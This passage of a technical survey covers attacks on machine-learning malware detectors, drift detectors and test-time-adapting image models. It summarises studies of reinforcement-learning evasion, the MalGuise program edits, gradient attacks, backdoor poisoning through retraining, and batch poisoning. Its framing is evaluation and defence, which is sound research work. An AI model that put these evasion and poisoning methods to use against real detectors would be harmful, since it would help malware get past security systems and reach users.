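An outsider may see only whether a detector blocks an app, and may get few attempts before the operator notices. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers who had 20 queries per app and saw only the verdict, not a score. The attack trains a reinforcement learning agent on a surrogate detector to choose which pieces of benign code to add and when to submit the result. During training, the agent gains a large reward for evading detection and loses a point for each edit and each detected submission.

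Across 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target detectors, the attack succeeded on 78.8% of malware. When McFadden and colleagues instead prepared apps that fooled the surrogate and sent them to the target without further changes, 43.3% evaded detection. They calculated each edit's effect on the features rather than building and running every modified app, so the figures depend on the added code working as expected.

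Evasion became easier as the detectors aged. The attack succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the detector's training year, 78.7% from the following year, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. The tests included only malware that all the detectors caught before modification. An operator who watches only the detection rate on unmodified malware would therefore miss part of the decline in the detector's performance.

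How researchers label malware also affects the result. When McFadden and colleagues required four antivirus engines instead of two to call an app malware, the detectors missed 46.9% of unmodified malware, down from 63.8%, but the attack success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They attribute the rise partly to better surrogates.

They then compared ways of maintaining a detector over three years. Monthly updates used 400 new labels, and adversarial training added adversarially modified copies of malware to the training set.

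| Maintenance | F1 score over time | Attack success, white-box | Attack success, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then monthly updates | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly updates that include newly attacked malware | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

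Ordinary monthly updates nearly doubled the F1 score but barely hindered the attacker. The very low success rates in the table apply only to attackers that kept using the strategy they had learned at the beginning. When a white-box attacker learned a new strategy against the adversarially trained detectors, it succeeded 9.9% of the time. In another test, where the defender trained against half of the available code pieces, attackers limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while attackers with the full set succeeded 91.3%.

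### A detector that realigns old and new malware each month

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a Windows malware detector, AdvDA, after each of its monthly updates, with both feature-level and file-level attacks. AdvDA converts each file into an image. One network, *g*, reduces the image to 512 numbers, and another, *f*, uses them to classify the file. Training minimises

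$$L\big(f(g(X_S)),Y_S\big) + \lambda_1 L\big(f(g(X_T)),Y_T\big) + \lambda_2\,\Omega(X_S,X_T,g)$$

The first two terms are the errors on old files $X_S$ and new files $X_T$. The third is large when an additional network can use the 512 numbers to distinguish old files from new ones. Reducing this term makes the numbers similar for old and new files, so what the classifier learns from the many labeled old files also applies to new files, few of which are labeled.

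The old malware dates from March to May 2024. For each update, Li and colleagues combined the old files with 500 labelled files from one month, then tested the detector on the next month. In the five test months, August to December, 35% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. The benign files had no dates, so Li and colleagues could not follow the second TESSERACT rule and had to assume that legitimate software stays the same.

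The feature-level attack used projected gradient descent to change the pixel values of the file's image, with full knowledge of the model and a limit of 2/255 or 8/255 on the changes. It produces an altered image but not a runnable program.

The file-level attack, MalGuise, edits the program:

1. It picks an instruction that calls another part of the program.
2. It replaces the call with a jump to a new section at the end of the file.
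3. The new section contains the original call, some instructions that do nothing, and a jump back.
4. The attack submits the modified file, reads the detector's score and uses it to choose the next edit.

The attack could try 40 options at each of six stages, or about 240 scored submissions per file. It did not require knowledge of the model's parameters, but it received far more feedback than the attackers in McFadden's tests.

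Li and colleagues compared nine configurations. One had no defence. Six trained on gradient attacks against the new files, each combining one of three treatments of the old files with one of the two limits. The other two trained on files modified by MalGuise, either new files only or both new and old. The researchers set three detection thresholds, allowing false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The table shows averages over the five months and three thresholds, and includes only the gradient-trained versions that used the 2/255 limit.

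| Attacked files used in training | Gradient attack, 2/255 | Gradient attack, 8/255 | MalGuise | Unmodified malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Gradient, new only | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| Gradient, new and old, to cause errors | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Gradient, new and old, to shift the output | 3.7% | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
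| MalGuise, new only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, new and old | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

The undefended detector failed against every gradient attack and against 12.9% of MalGuise attacks. Against gradient attacks, Li and colleagues recommend the version that shifts the output. Attacks succeed against it 3.7% of the time, slightly above the lowest rate of 3.2%, but it detects more unmodified malware. Against MalGuise, they recommend training only on new attacked files.

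MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads a file's raw bytes, so its low success rate here is due more to AdvDA than to any weakness in the attack. Li and colleagues suggest that a network pre-trained on photographs responds mainly to the overall structure of an image and ignores small local changes. An attacker who knew that the detector worked from images might choose edits that change the image more.

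### Why attacking the old files helped only once

Adding attacks on old files to the training data cut the success rate of gradient attacks from 28.6% to below 4%, with little loss of detection. Li and colleagues explain that gradient attacks change different files in similar ways, so what the detector learns from old files carries over to new ones.

MalGuise edits depend on where each program makes its calls, and training on modified old files helps less against attacks on new ones. It lowered the attack's success rate only from 5.1% to 3.2%, while detection of unmodified malware fell 32 to 44 percentage points below the undefended level, depending on the false positive setting. The modified files replaced the unmodified old malware in training, so the detector learned from old files that resembled neither ordinary malware nor the new month's malware. The experiment did not include training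 on both the unmodified files and modified copies, which might have avoided much of the loss.

In a rough calculation, the version of the detector with the lowest attack success rate lets through the most malware. If attackers apply MalGuise to 1,000 malicious files, and the measured success rates hold for every file that the detector would otherwise catch, the undefended detector catches about 612, the version trained on new attacked files 664, and the version trained on both new and old ones 303.

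Training a detector against either gradient attacks or MalGuise did not reliably protect it against the other. Gradient attacks change almost every pixel slightly, whereas MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places, so training on one gives the detector no examples of the other. The recommended version withstood gradient attacks that changed pixels by up to 2/255 but failed 86.7% of the time at 8/255. Training at the higher limit reduced the failure rate to 15.6% but also lowered detection of unmodified malware to 60.1%.

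### Results to report separately

Averaging success rates across attacks hides much of the difference between them. For the undefended detector, the average for the 2/255 gradient attack and MalGuise is about 56%, which is not representative of either attack's success rate.

Evaluators should also report results separately for each false positive rate. With gradient training on new files only, the 2/255 attack succeeded 40% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. A lower false positive rate requires a higher detection threshold, so an attacker does not have to reduce a file's score as much to evade detection.

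The success rate of attacks also varies from month to month. MalGuise's success rate against the undefended detector averaged 12.9% across the five months, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. An operator who tested only one month could have concluded that the detector was much more or much less robust than it usually was.

Each result should include the number of files attacked. To compare all nine configurations fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that every one of them detected. That left 541 files for November at the 2% setting but only 54 for September at 0.5%. With 54 files, a measured rate of 13% has a 95% margin of about 9 percentage points either way. The shared set also leaves out malware that the weakest configuration missed, so it contains mostly files that the detectors recognised confidently. Attacks would probably succeed more often on the full set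 of detected malware.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers mostly use simple tricks and that researchers have concentrated on the wrong threat. Apruzzese and colleagues found no gradient attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse. A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which its detector had been uncertain. They found that most were unlike anything in the training data, and that some of the others used tricks known for decades.

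Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The number of queries therefore doesn't measure the attacker's working time, which the researchers consider more important.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the objection to network intrusion detection, where outsiders normally can't access the model's gradients or easily query it, and where changing one traffic measurement often changes others.

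The evidence that attackers avoid gradients is incomplete, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot prove it (yet)." One cannot tell from an evasive file how somebody made it. Their phishing sample also contained only pages for which the detector's output was uncertain, so it would have missed any attack that caused the detector to classify a page as safe with high confidence.

Gradient attacks can be the easiest option when the model is public. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a model that identifies file types for Gmail so that each attachment goes to the right malware scanner. Google had published the parameters it used in Gmail. The researchers used gradients to choose which bytes to change, and 13 changed bytes were enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases, sending malware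 to a scanner meant for another kind of file. They worked with Gmail staff to confirm that some samples passed the whole system. Google has since deployed a defended version, and a well-resourced attacker must change 50 bytes to fool it 20% of the time. The study shows that such an attack can work on a major product, but it doesn't show that criminals have used one.

The results from McFadden and colleagues partly support the objection. An attacker who chose code pieces and submission times at random still evaded detectors 59.4% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the learned strategy. Any test of a deployed detector should include a random attack like this, because it takes little effort and many real attackers could do it.

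A malware detector that passes a gradient test may still fail against attackers who know less about it. Li and colleagues' recommended gradient defence stopped most attacks limited to pixel changes of 2/255. MalGuise, which had no such limit, still succeeded 11.6% of the time without access to the model's parameters. If a detector's parameters are secret, testing should prioritise file-level attacks with realistic query limits. Gradient tests become more important when attackers can download the model or buy a product that contains it.

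## Testing the drift detector together with the model

Malware that fools a classifier can still be caught if the operator also runs a drift detector. If the detector flags the altered file as unlike the training data, an analyst may examine it and recognise it as malware. An attacker therefore has to evade both the classifier and the detector, so an evaluator has to test them together. Attackers can also exploit the drift detector by hiding a real change in the data or faking one.

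### What drift detectors compute

A drift detector flags anything unfamiliar, harmful or not, unlike a filter for harmful prompts, which flags known kinds of misuse. Some drift detectors compare whole batches of data, while others, including CADE and Transcendent, score each file separately.

Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, train a network called an autoencoder, which compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the features from them. Training minimises

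$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2 + y_{ij}\max(0,\,m-d_{ij})^2\right]$$

The first term is the difference between a file's features $x$ and their reconstruction $\hat x$. In the second, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the compressed versions of two files, and $y_{ij}$ is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they do not. This term pulls files of the same class together and pushes files of different classes until they are at least $m$ apart.

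CADE then finds the centre of each class *i* and measures the distance $d_i$ from a new file to that centre. The drift score is

$$A = \min_i \frac{|d_i - \tilde d_i|}{\text{MAD}_i}$$

Here $\tilde d_i$ is the median distance from the centre among the training files of class *i*, and $\text{MAD}_i$ measures how much those distances vary. CADE flags a file if the score is above 3.5. Suppose benign files have a median distance of 2 and a MAD of 0.5. A file at distance 4.5 scores 5 against the benign class, so CADE flags it unless it fits another class. A file at the centre scores 4, so CADE could also flag malware that an attacker moves too close to the benign centre.

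In tests that left one of eight Android malware families out of the training data, CADE found the missing family with an average F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.80 for the earlier method Transcend. Yang, Guo and colleagues assumed clean training data and left attacks on CADE to future work.

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, improved the earlier method and named the result Transcendent. It starts from a measure $\alpha$ of how unusual a file is for a class. With a linear classifier, files near the boundary between benign and malicious count as more unusual. The p-value of a new file $x$ for class $y$ is the share of the class's $n_y$ known files that are at least as unusual:

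$$p_y(x) = \frac{\left|\{\,i \in y : \alpha_i \ge \alpha(x)\,\}\right|}{n_y}$$

If 20 of 1,000 known benign files are at least as unusual as a new file, the new file's p-value for the benign class is 0.02. A file's credibility is its p-value for the class the classifier chose. Its confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. A file that the classifier calls benign, with p-values of 0.32 for benign and 0.08 for malicious, has a credibility of 0.32 and a confidence of 0.92. The operator uses data from the training period to set a minimum credibility for each class.

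### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response is rejection, meaning the operator does not act on the classifier's verdict. Barbero and colleagues trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, its average F1 score over time was 0.48. The best version of Transcendent trains ten models on different parts of the data and accepts a verdict only if most of them support it. This raised the score to 0.95 on the apps it accepted. Rejecting apps based on the classifier's own probabilities gave a score of only 0.53.

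The score of 0.95 leaves out the rejected apps, which still need handling. Transcendent rejected an average of about 26 apps a day, well below the 80 that an average company can review. A system can also respond to rejected cases automatically with a milder measure. For example, a website that suspects an account is fake could require proof of identity if the verdict is reliable and a simple puzzle if it is not.

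Human review also supplies labels for retraining. Yang, Guo and colleagues retrained a classifier that had an F1 score of 0.70 on a newer collection of apps, adding 100 labelled apps from that collection to its training data. The score rose to 0.91 with apps selected with CADE and to 0.71 with apps selected with Transcend.

An alarm can also be used to trigger retraining. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* reports 400 experiments on this, using the five largest families in a collection of Android malware. The task was to distinguish samples of one family, sorted by date and split into batches of 50, from a fixed sample of another. The researchers tested five retraining policies, three of which used a drift detector, on 20 pairs of families with four kinds of classifier.

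The most accurate of the three detectors uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region where most of a batch's files lie. The detector calculates the ratio of files outside this region to files inside it, and raises an alarm if the ratio in a later batch differs by more than a set amount. The table shows the averages for a neural-network classifier.

| When the classifier is retrained | Accuracy | Retraining runs avoided |
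|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| Alarm from one-class support vector machine | 94.9% | Over 65% |
| Alarm from a change in how files cluster | 94.8% | Over 58% |
| Alarm from a statistical comparison of batches | 93.8% | Over 69% |
| At every batch | 96.7% | None |

Waiting for an alarm before retraining cut the number of training runs by about two thirds but raised the error rate from 3.3% to 5.1%. Both error rates would probably be higher in real use, because the researchers tuned the classifiers on the test data. They also assumed that correct labels were available as soon as an alarm sounded, and they did not test whether the classifiers could distinguish malware from benign apps.

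The experiments had no attacker either. An attacker cannot change the date of scheduled retraining but may be able to prevent or trigger an alarm. An evaluator should therefore test for harmful changes that raise no alarm and for false alarms that cause needless reviews or retraining.

### Harmful changes that raise no alarm

Many drift detectors compare the data in two time windows, such as this week and last week. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved that such detectors miss certain changes however much data they receive and however well they measure differences. Suppose inputs arrive at a steady rate and a share $f(t)$ of them at time *t* comes from a new source. The detector misses the change if, for every pair of windows $W_1$ and $W_2$ that it compares,

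$$\frac{1}{|W_1|}\int_{W_1} f(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{|W_2|}\int_{W_2} f(t)\,dt$$

The new source has the same average share in both windows. If a malware family makes up 70% of the files on Mondays and none on other days, its share is 10% in every seven-day window. A detector that compares each seven days with the previous seven will always miss the weekly peak. It could detect the start of the campaign, when only the later window contains the malware.

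A detector that compares each week with a fixed reference period can also miss the start. If the family made up a steady 10% of files during the reference period, the attacker can switch to sending them only on Mondays without changing the weekly average. A reference period that keeps growing avoids this problem, because any change in the share after the initial period eventually makes the windows differ.

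Hinder and colleagues confirmed most of these predictions on simple artificial data. A detector with two sliding windows of 100 points each missed a repeating change, but one with a growing reference period caught it in nearly every run. Lengthening a fixed reference period from 100 to 150 points also made the change detectable. Operators can therefore combine detectors with different windows, so that a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. Detectors that look for change within a single window do not have this weakness.

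A drift detector can also miss a change because of what it compares. Suppose half of all apps request access to text messages and the other half to contacts. If half of the apps later request both and half request neither, a detector that checks each permission separately finds no difference.

CADE and Transcendent score files one at a time, so an attacker cannot evade them by sending malware at regular intervals. But neither can flag malware whose extracted features match those of ordinary benign apps. An operator can estimate how much harmful change the detectors miss by having analysts label a random sample of unflagged files.

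### False alarms

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish two ways of poisoning a system that watches for drift. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker adds separate corrupted examples, such as apps with wrong labels. Korycki and Krawczyk expect this to distort how the classifier adapts to a real change without causing a false alarm. In concept-based poisoning, the attacker adds a group of similar examples that looks like a real new trend, such as several hundred apps that resemble each other but no other apps. This can cause a false alarm, and during a real change it can make the classifier learn the wrong thing or stop it from adapting.

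They tested both on 12 data streams, including records of network intrusions and attacks on connected devices. The instance-based attack mislabeled 5% to 25% of the examples. The concept-based attack inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 examples each. They used five standard drift detectors to determine when the classifier should adapt. At high levels of instance-based poisoning, the classifier's accuracy often approached that of random guessing, and under concept-based poisoning it fell even lower. The concept-based attack also used far less data, since 100 groups contain only 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of the shortest streams.

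Korycki and Krawczyk's drift detector, a small neural network that limits the influence of extreme examples, was much more robust. But nobody designed an attack against it, and the mislabelled examples were random. The experiments measured the classifier's accuracy but not the number of false alarms, so they do not show how much of the damage came from needless retraining.

An attacker can waste analysts' time without corrupting any labels. Transcendent rejects an average of 26 files a day, so 54 extra rejections would fill a daily capacity of 80. The extra files can be harmless as long as they are unfamiliar, and real malware may wait while analysts label them. An evaluator can measure this by adding increasing numbers of unusual but harmless files and recording how much drifting malware the analysts still reach, how often the system retrains, and how accurate it is afterwards.

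### Attacking the classifier and CADE together

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks against a malware classifier and a drift detector in combination, and knew of no earlier attack on a malware drift detector. In their experiments, analysts review the 500 most drifted files of a month and block any malware among them. An attack succeeds only if the classifier calls the malware benign and the file is not among those 500. For *n* malicious files, each with the same change *u*, joint success is

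$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_i+u)=\text{benign}\right]\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[s(x_i+u) < s_{500}\right]$$

where *s* is the drift score and $s_{500}$ is the score of the 500th most drifted file. They used two data sets:

| | Bodmas (Windows) | AndroZoo (Android) |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | January 2007 to September 2019 | January to December 2019 |
| Training files | 4,741 malicious, 17,565 benign | 4,542 malicious, 40,947 benign |
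| Month under review | November 2019 | February 2020 |
| Files that month | 2,494 malicious, 3,718 benign | 406 malicious, 3,697 benign |
| Features an attacker can change | 17 of 2,381 | All 16,978 |

Reviewing 500 files covers 8% of the files in the Bodmas month and 12% of those in the AndroZoo month. The attacker can raise feature values but not lower them, because adding something to a program is less likely to break it than removing something. For AndroZoo, the attacker adds between 50 and 500 features, chosen from the 200 or 1,000 that seem most important.

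The attacker knows 10% of the malicious and 10% of the benign training files, and uses them to train a surrogate for either the classifier or CADE's autoencoder. With a surrogate classifier, the attacker looks for a change that makes it classify malware as benign. With a surrogate autoencoder, the attacker looks for one that moves malware towards the benign centre.

Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. With the surrogate classifier on Bodmas, the attack success rate was 77.7% when each of the 17 features could increase by a quarter of its range, 97.6% at half the range and 100% at three quarters.

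When an attack had to evade both the classifier and CADE, making large changes even larger could make it succeed less often. High values in several features at once form patterns that no training file had, so CADE's autoencoder places the altered malware far from the benign centre. The classifier labels the file benign, but the file's drift score puts it on the analysts' list. Joint success fell faster for the attack that used the surrogate classifier, because that attack does not account for distance from the benign centre.

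Joint success depended on which features the attacker added as well as how many. On AndroZoo, it fell for two of the three surrogates when the attacker added 100 features instead of 50, in both cases choosing from the 200 most important. It could rise again when the attacker added 200 features chosen from 1,000, because the larger pool included features that made malware look benign without making it look as unusual.

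### Why Transcendent behaved differently

Yang, Lie and Papernot ranked files for Transcendent by credibility multiplied by confidence, with low values meaning more drift. Credibility and confidence both depend on a file's distance from the boundary between benign and malicious. If an attacker pushes malware far into the benign side, CADE may flag it because it is far from the benign centre, while Transcendent treats it as typical because it is far from the boundary.

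Large changes made with the surrogate classifier worked better against Transcendent than those made with a surrogate autoencoder, while the reverse was true for CADE. The classifier-based changes push malware towards the region where the classifier is most certain that files are benign, usually away from the decision boundary.

That comparison used a version of Transcendent built on an autoencoder like CADE's. On Bodmas, attackers had much more success against a version built on the last layer of a classifier. Training a classifier separates benign and malicious files less than training CADE's autoencoder does, so a smaller move can make malware look typically benign. Sharing a representation with the classifier seems to make a drift detector a weaker second line of defence.

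### When more poison helped less

The same researchers also used the changes as backdoor triggers. The attacker adds a trigger to benign files and submits them, and analysts correctly label them benign. The operator then adds these files to the training data and retrains both the classifier and the drift detector from scratch. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to malware.

With the largest changes on Bodmas and a surrogate classifier, 100 poisoned files were enough for the backdoor to fool the retrained classifier every time. Adding more poisoned files could lower joint success for both CADE and Transcendent built on an autoencoder. An autoencoder has to keep files distinguishable to reconstruct them, and space near the benign centre is limited. As poisoned files accumulate, the autoencoder may place files with the trigger further out, including the attacker's malware.

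In one case with a small autoencoder, the average distance of triggered malware from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder on the same data, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, so operators cannot rely on this effect for protection. The experiment added only the attacker's files, whereas in practice the autoencoder would have to fit other new files as well.

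### Measuring joint success

Yang, Lie and Papernot's results show why an evaluator cannot work out joint risk from separate tests. If an attack fools the classifier on a share *c* of files and keeps a share *d* off the review list, the share that does both lies between

$$\max(0,\; c+d-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(c,\; d)$$

Multiplying *c* by *d* gives the right answer if the two outcomes are independent, but here both depend on the same changes to the file.

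Combining the best results from different attacks can overstate how often an attack gets past both the classifier and the drift detector. Suppose small changes to 1,000 files fool the classifier on 780 and keep 900 off the detector's list, so between 680 and 780 files do both. Large changes fool the classifier on all 1,000 but keep only 400 off the list, so 400 succeed. Multiplying the highest rate against each part gives 90%, although neither attack succeeds on more than 78% of files. The evaluator has to apply each attack to a set of files and count how many get past both the classifier and the detector.

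The result also depends on how many files analysts can review. Yang, Lie and Papernot set the cut-off using a month without attacks, as if each altered file arrived alone. If an attacker sends 2,000 files at once and analysts can review only 500, at least 1,500 will escape review, even if they all look highly unusual. An evaluator should therefore report joint success for several review capacities and attack sizes.

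The largest gap in the study is that each attack used only one surrogate. None searched for a change that would fool the classifier and keep the drift score low at the same time. An adaptive attack could do this by minimising

$$L\left(\hat y(x+u),\,\text{benign}\right) + \mu\, s(x+u)$$

where $\mu$ controls how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding review. The attacker would try several values of $\mu$ and keep the change with the highest joint success on surrogates of both parts. Joint success might then stop falling as the permitted changes grow, since an attacker who is allowed large changes can always choose smaller ones. Until someone runs that attack, the drop in success against CADE may reflect a weakness of these particular attacks more than the strength of the defence.

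The study also tested only feature-level attacks and assumed that analysts recognise all the malware they review. A fuller test would use file-level attacks and assume a realistic rate of analyst error.

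## Poisoning through live adaptation and user feedback

In the malware example, an attacker's app can change the detector only after analysts have labelled the app and the operator has retrained on it, which may take weeks. Other systems learn directly from use. An image classifier may adjust to every batch of photographs it receives, and a chatbot's operator may train it on users' votes for or against its answers. In these systems, inputs at deployment are also training data, so one user can change the answers that other users get.

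The usual historical example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016, but it is weak evidence of poisoning. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Some of the messages came from a command that made Tay repeat a user's words, which requires no learning. In its apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not explain how Tay learned.

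### How a model adapts to its inputs

Test-time adaptation helps a deployed model cope with drift when nobody has labelled the new data. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, describe two ways of doing it. One uses the batch normalisation layers found in many image networks, which rescale each internal value $z$:

$$z_{\text{out}} = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

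In an ordinary deployed model, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the training data and stay fixed. An adapting model recalculates them from the photographs it has just received, often 200 at a time. If fog lowers a value in every photograph, subtracting the new mean corrects for it.

The other way is to update a few parameters, usually $\gamma$ and $\beta$, by gradient descent. Without labels, the model has to learn from its own predictions. A common method named TENT reduces their entropy,

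$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class *c*. Entropy is low when the model is confident, so each update makes the model more confident in its current answers, including the wrong ones. Jailbreak detectors that train on their own labels carry a similar risk.

One user's images can affect how the network processes another user's photographs in the same batch. Suppose a batch contains 190 ordinary photographs, whose values at some point in the network have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. A photograph with a value of 6 is normalised to 1. If an attacker adds ten images with a value of 15, the batch's mean rises to 5.5 and its standard deviation to 2.4, so the same photograph is normalised to 0.2. Later layers then receive a different number, and the network may assign the photograph a different class.

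If the model recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from scratch for each batch, this effect ends with the batch. Changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ carry over to later batches.

### Changing the answers that other users get

Wu and colleagues tested how far an attacker could exploit this if they had full knowledge of the current model and could see every photograph in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker picks another user's photograph and a wrong label for the model to give it. They leave that photograph unchanged and use projected gradient descent to design other images for the same batch.

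The experiments used ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially damaged photographs in 1,000 classes. With ten malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods the model used. On a damaged version of CIFAR-10, ten malicious images succeeded in only about a quarter of trials, while 40 succeeded in 83% to 93%. An attacker could also keep most other predictions correct. One version of the CIFAR-10 attack succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the remaining photographs by only about 2 percentage points.

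In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker with much less knowledge, who knows which adaptation method the operator uses but never sees the model's parameters or answers. The attacker trains a surrogate model on different photographs, prepares poisoned images in advance and submits them to lower the model's overall accuracy. The images may differ from real photographs by up to 32/255 per colour value, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

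DUA is a method that updates its normalisation statistics after every image. Ten images poisoned with only random noise cut the accuracy of a model using DUA from 76.20% to 41.83%. TENT was much harder to damage. After 40 batches of only poisoned images, 8,000 images in all, a model using TENT lost 12.5 points of accuracy on foggy photographs and 15.2 on low-contrast ones.

### What a realistic attacker can do

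Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that both studies assumed an unrealistically capable attacker. An outsider cannot normally read the parameters of a model that changes with every batch, see what other users have submitted, or expect to deliver all the poisoned data before adaptation starts. Repeated queries can also alert the operator, so Su and colleagues count every query towards the attacker's budget.

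The paper's own attacker knows only the model's starting parameters, which may be public, and sees the model's answers to images the attacker submits. These answers are used to keep a surrogate close to the live model. Poisoned images must also produce internal values similar to those of ordinary photographs, so that their effect carries over to other users' inputs.

Su and colleagues adapted the earlier attacks to these rules and added two of their own. One makes the model unsure which of the wrong classes to choose, and the other makes it confident in a single wrong class. The table shows error rates on other users' photographs, which come from the damaged version of CIFAR-10. EATA, CoTTA and ROID are more cautious adaptation methods than TENT. The last column gives the average over seven methods.

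| Attack | TENT | EATA | CoTTA | ROID | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 18.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, adapted | 26.0% | 18.9% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 20.1% |
| Cong and colleagues, adapted | 33.8% | 23.4% | 16.6% | 18.8% | 21.7% |
| Confident in a wrong class | 54.1% | 45.2% | 18.1% | 19.1% | 35.6% |
| Unsure among wrong classes | 73.9% | 29.7% | 17.5% | 17.0% | 36.3% |

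The earlier attacks did far less harm under the stricter rules, and Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than researchers had believed. This is true of CoTTA and ROID, but not of TENT. Under either of the new attacks, TENT made more errors than a model that never adapts, which gets 43.8% of these photographs wrong.

Su and colleagues also added safeguards one at a time to a simple method that minimises entropy. Ignoring inputs on which the model was unsure cut the error rate under the second attack from 73.9% to 35.9%. Training the model to give the same answer for randomly altered copies of each photograph, such as crops, cut it to 20.1%. Using a slowly changing average of past parameters made little further difference under the second attack, but cut the error rate under the first attack from 24.0% to 20.2%.

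### Attacks with unmodified photographs and with triggers

Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) found in *R.I.P* that the random copies can help an attacker. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and doesn't alter any images. As in Goodfellow's argument against fixed models, the attacker finds photographs that the model gets wrong and submits them again. But this model also learns from the resubmitted photographs. It makes random copies of each one and trains on them with its own wrong label, which gradually extends the wrong class into the right one. Eventually the model may stop predicting the right class at all, which Hoang and colleagues call collapse.

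One study tested attacks on seven adaptation methods, using 500 batches of up to 64 photographs. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, a frozen model had an error rate of 39.4%. Without an attack, all seven methods beat the frozen model or came close. Under attack, they all did worse than it, with error rates from 41.6% to 56.9%. On the damaged version of CIFAR-10, where adaptation helps much more, every method still beat the frozen model under attack. However, the attacker occupied the input stream for the whole test, which Su and colleagues would consider unrealistic for a shared service.

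The two studies' results for random copies probably differ because their attacks work differently. Cropping or recolouring an image can disrupt the small pixel changes that Su's attacks depend on. Hoang's photographs contain no such changes, so the model makes the same mistake on every copy. A tester who tried only one of these attacks would draw the wrong conclusion about the safeguard.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that uses adaptation to create something close to a backdoor without access to the training data. The attacker submits images that make the model misclassify photographs in the same batch that contain a chosen trigger, such as a small patch. The attacker knows the starting model but not the adaptation method or other users' inputs. On the damaged version of CIFAR-10, the model gave the attacker's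 chosen label to 79% to 96% of photographs with the trigger, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method, compared with about 3% without the attack.

The attack is also hard to notice. An operator without labels can watch how often the model predicts each class, and earlier targeted attacks made it predict one class conspicuously often. Nguyen and Nguyen kept these frequencies close to normal. Ignoring uncertain inputs didn't help either, because the model was more certain about the attacker's images than about ordinary ones. CoTTA, which averages past parameters, reduced the success rate to about 13%, but attackers who prepared for CoTTA by cropping, blurring and flipping their own images raised the rate to about 41%.

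Operators can avoid much of this risk by not letting strangers share an adapting model. Wu and colleagues point out that methods which adapt to one input at a time make independent predictions, though they usually perform worse. If a batch has to be shared, the operator can combine its statistics with those from training:

$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_{\text{train}} + (1-\tau)\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + (1-\tau)\sigma^2_{\text{batch}}$$

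If the training data in the earlier example also had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, $\tau = 0.6$ would bring the normalised value back from 0.2 to about 0.5. When Wu and colleagues used this setting with an adversarially trained network on ImageNet-C, attacks with 20 malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded only about 20% of the time. Attacks with more malicious images could still succeed.

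### Votes on a chatbot's answers

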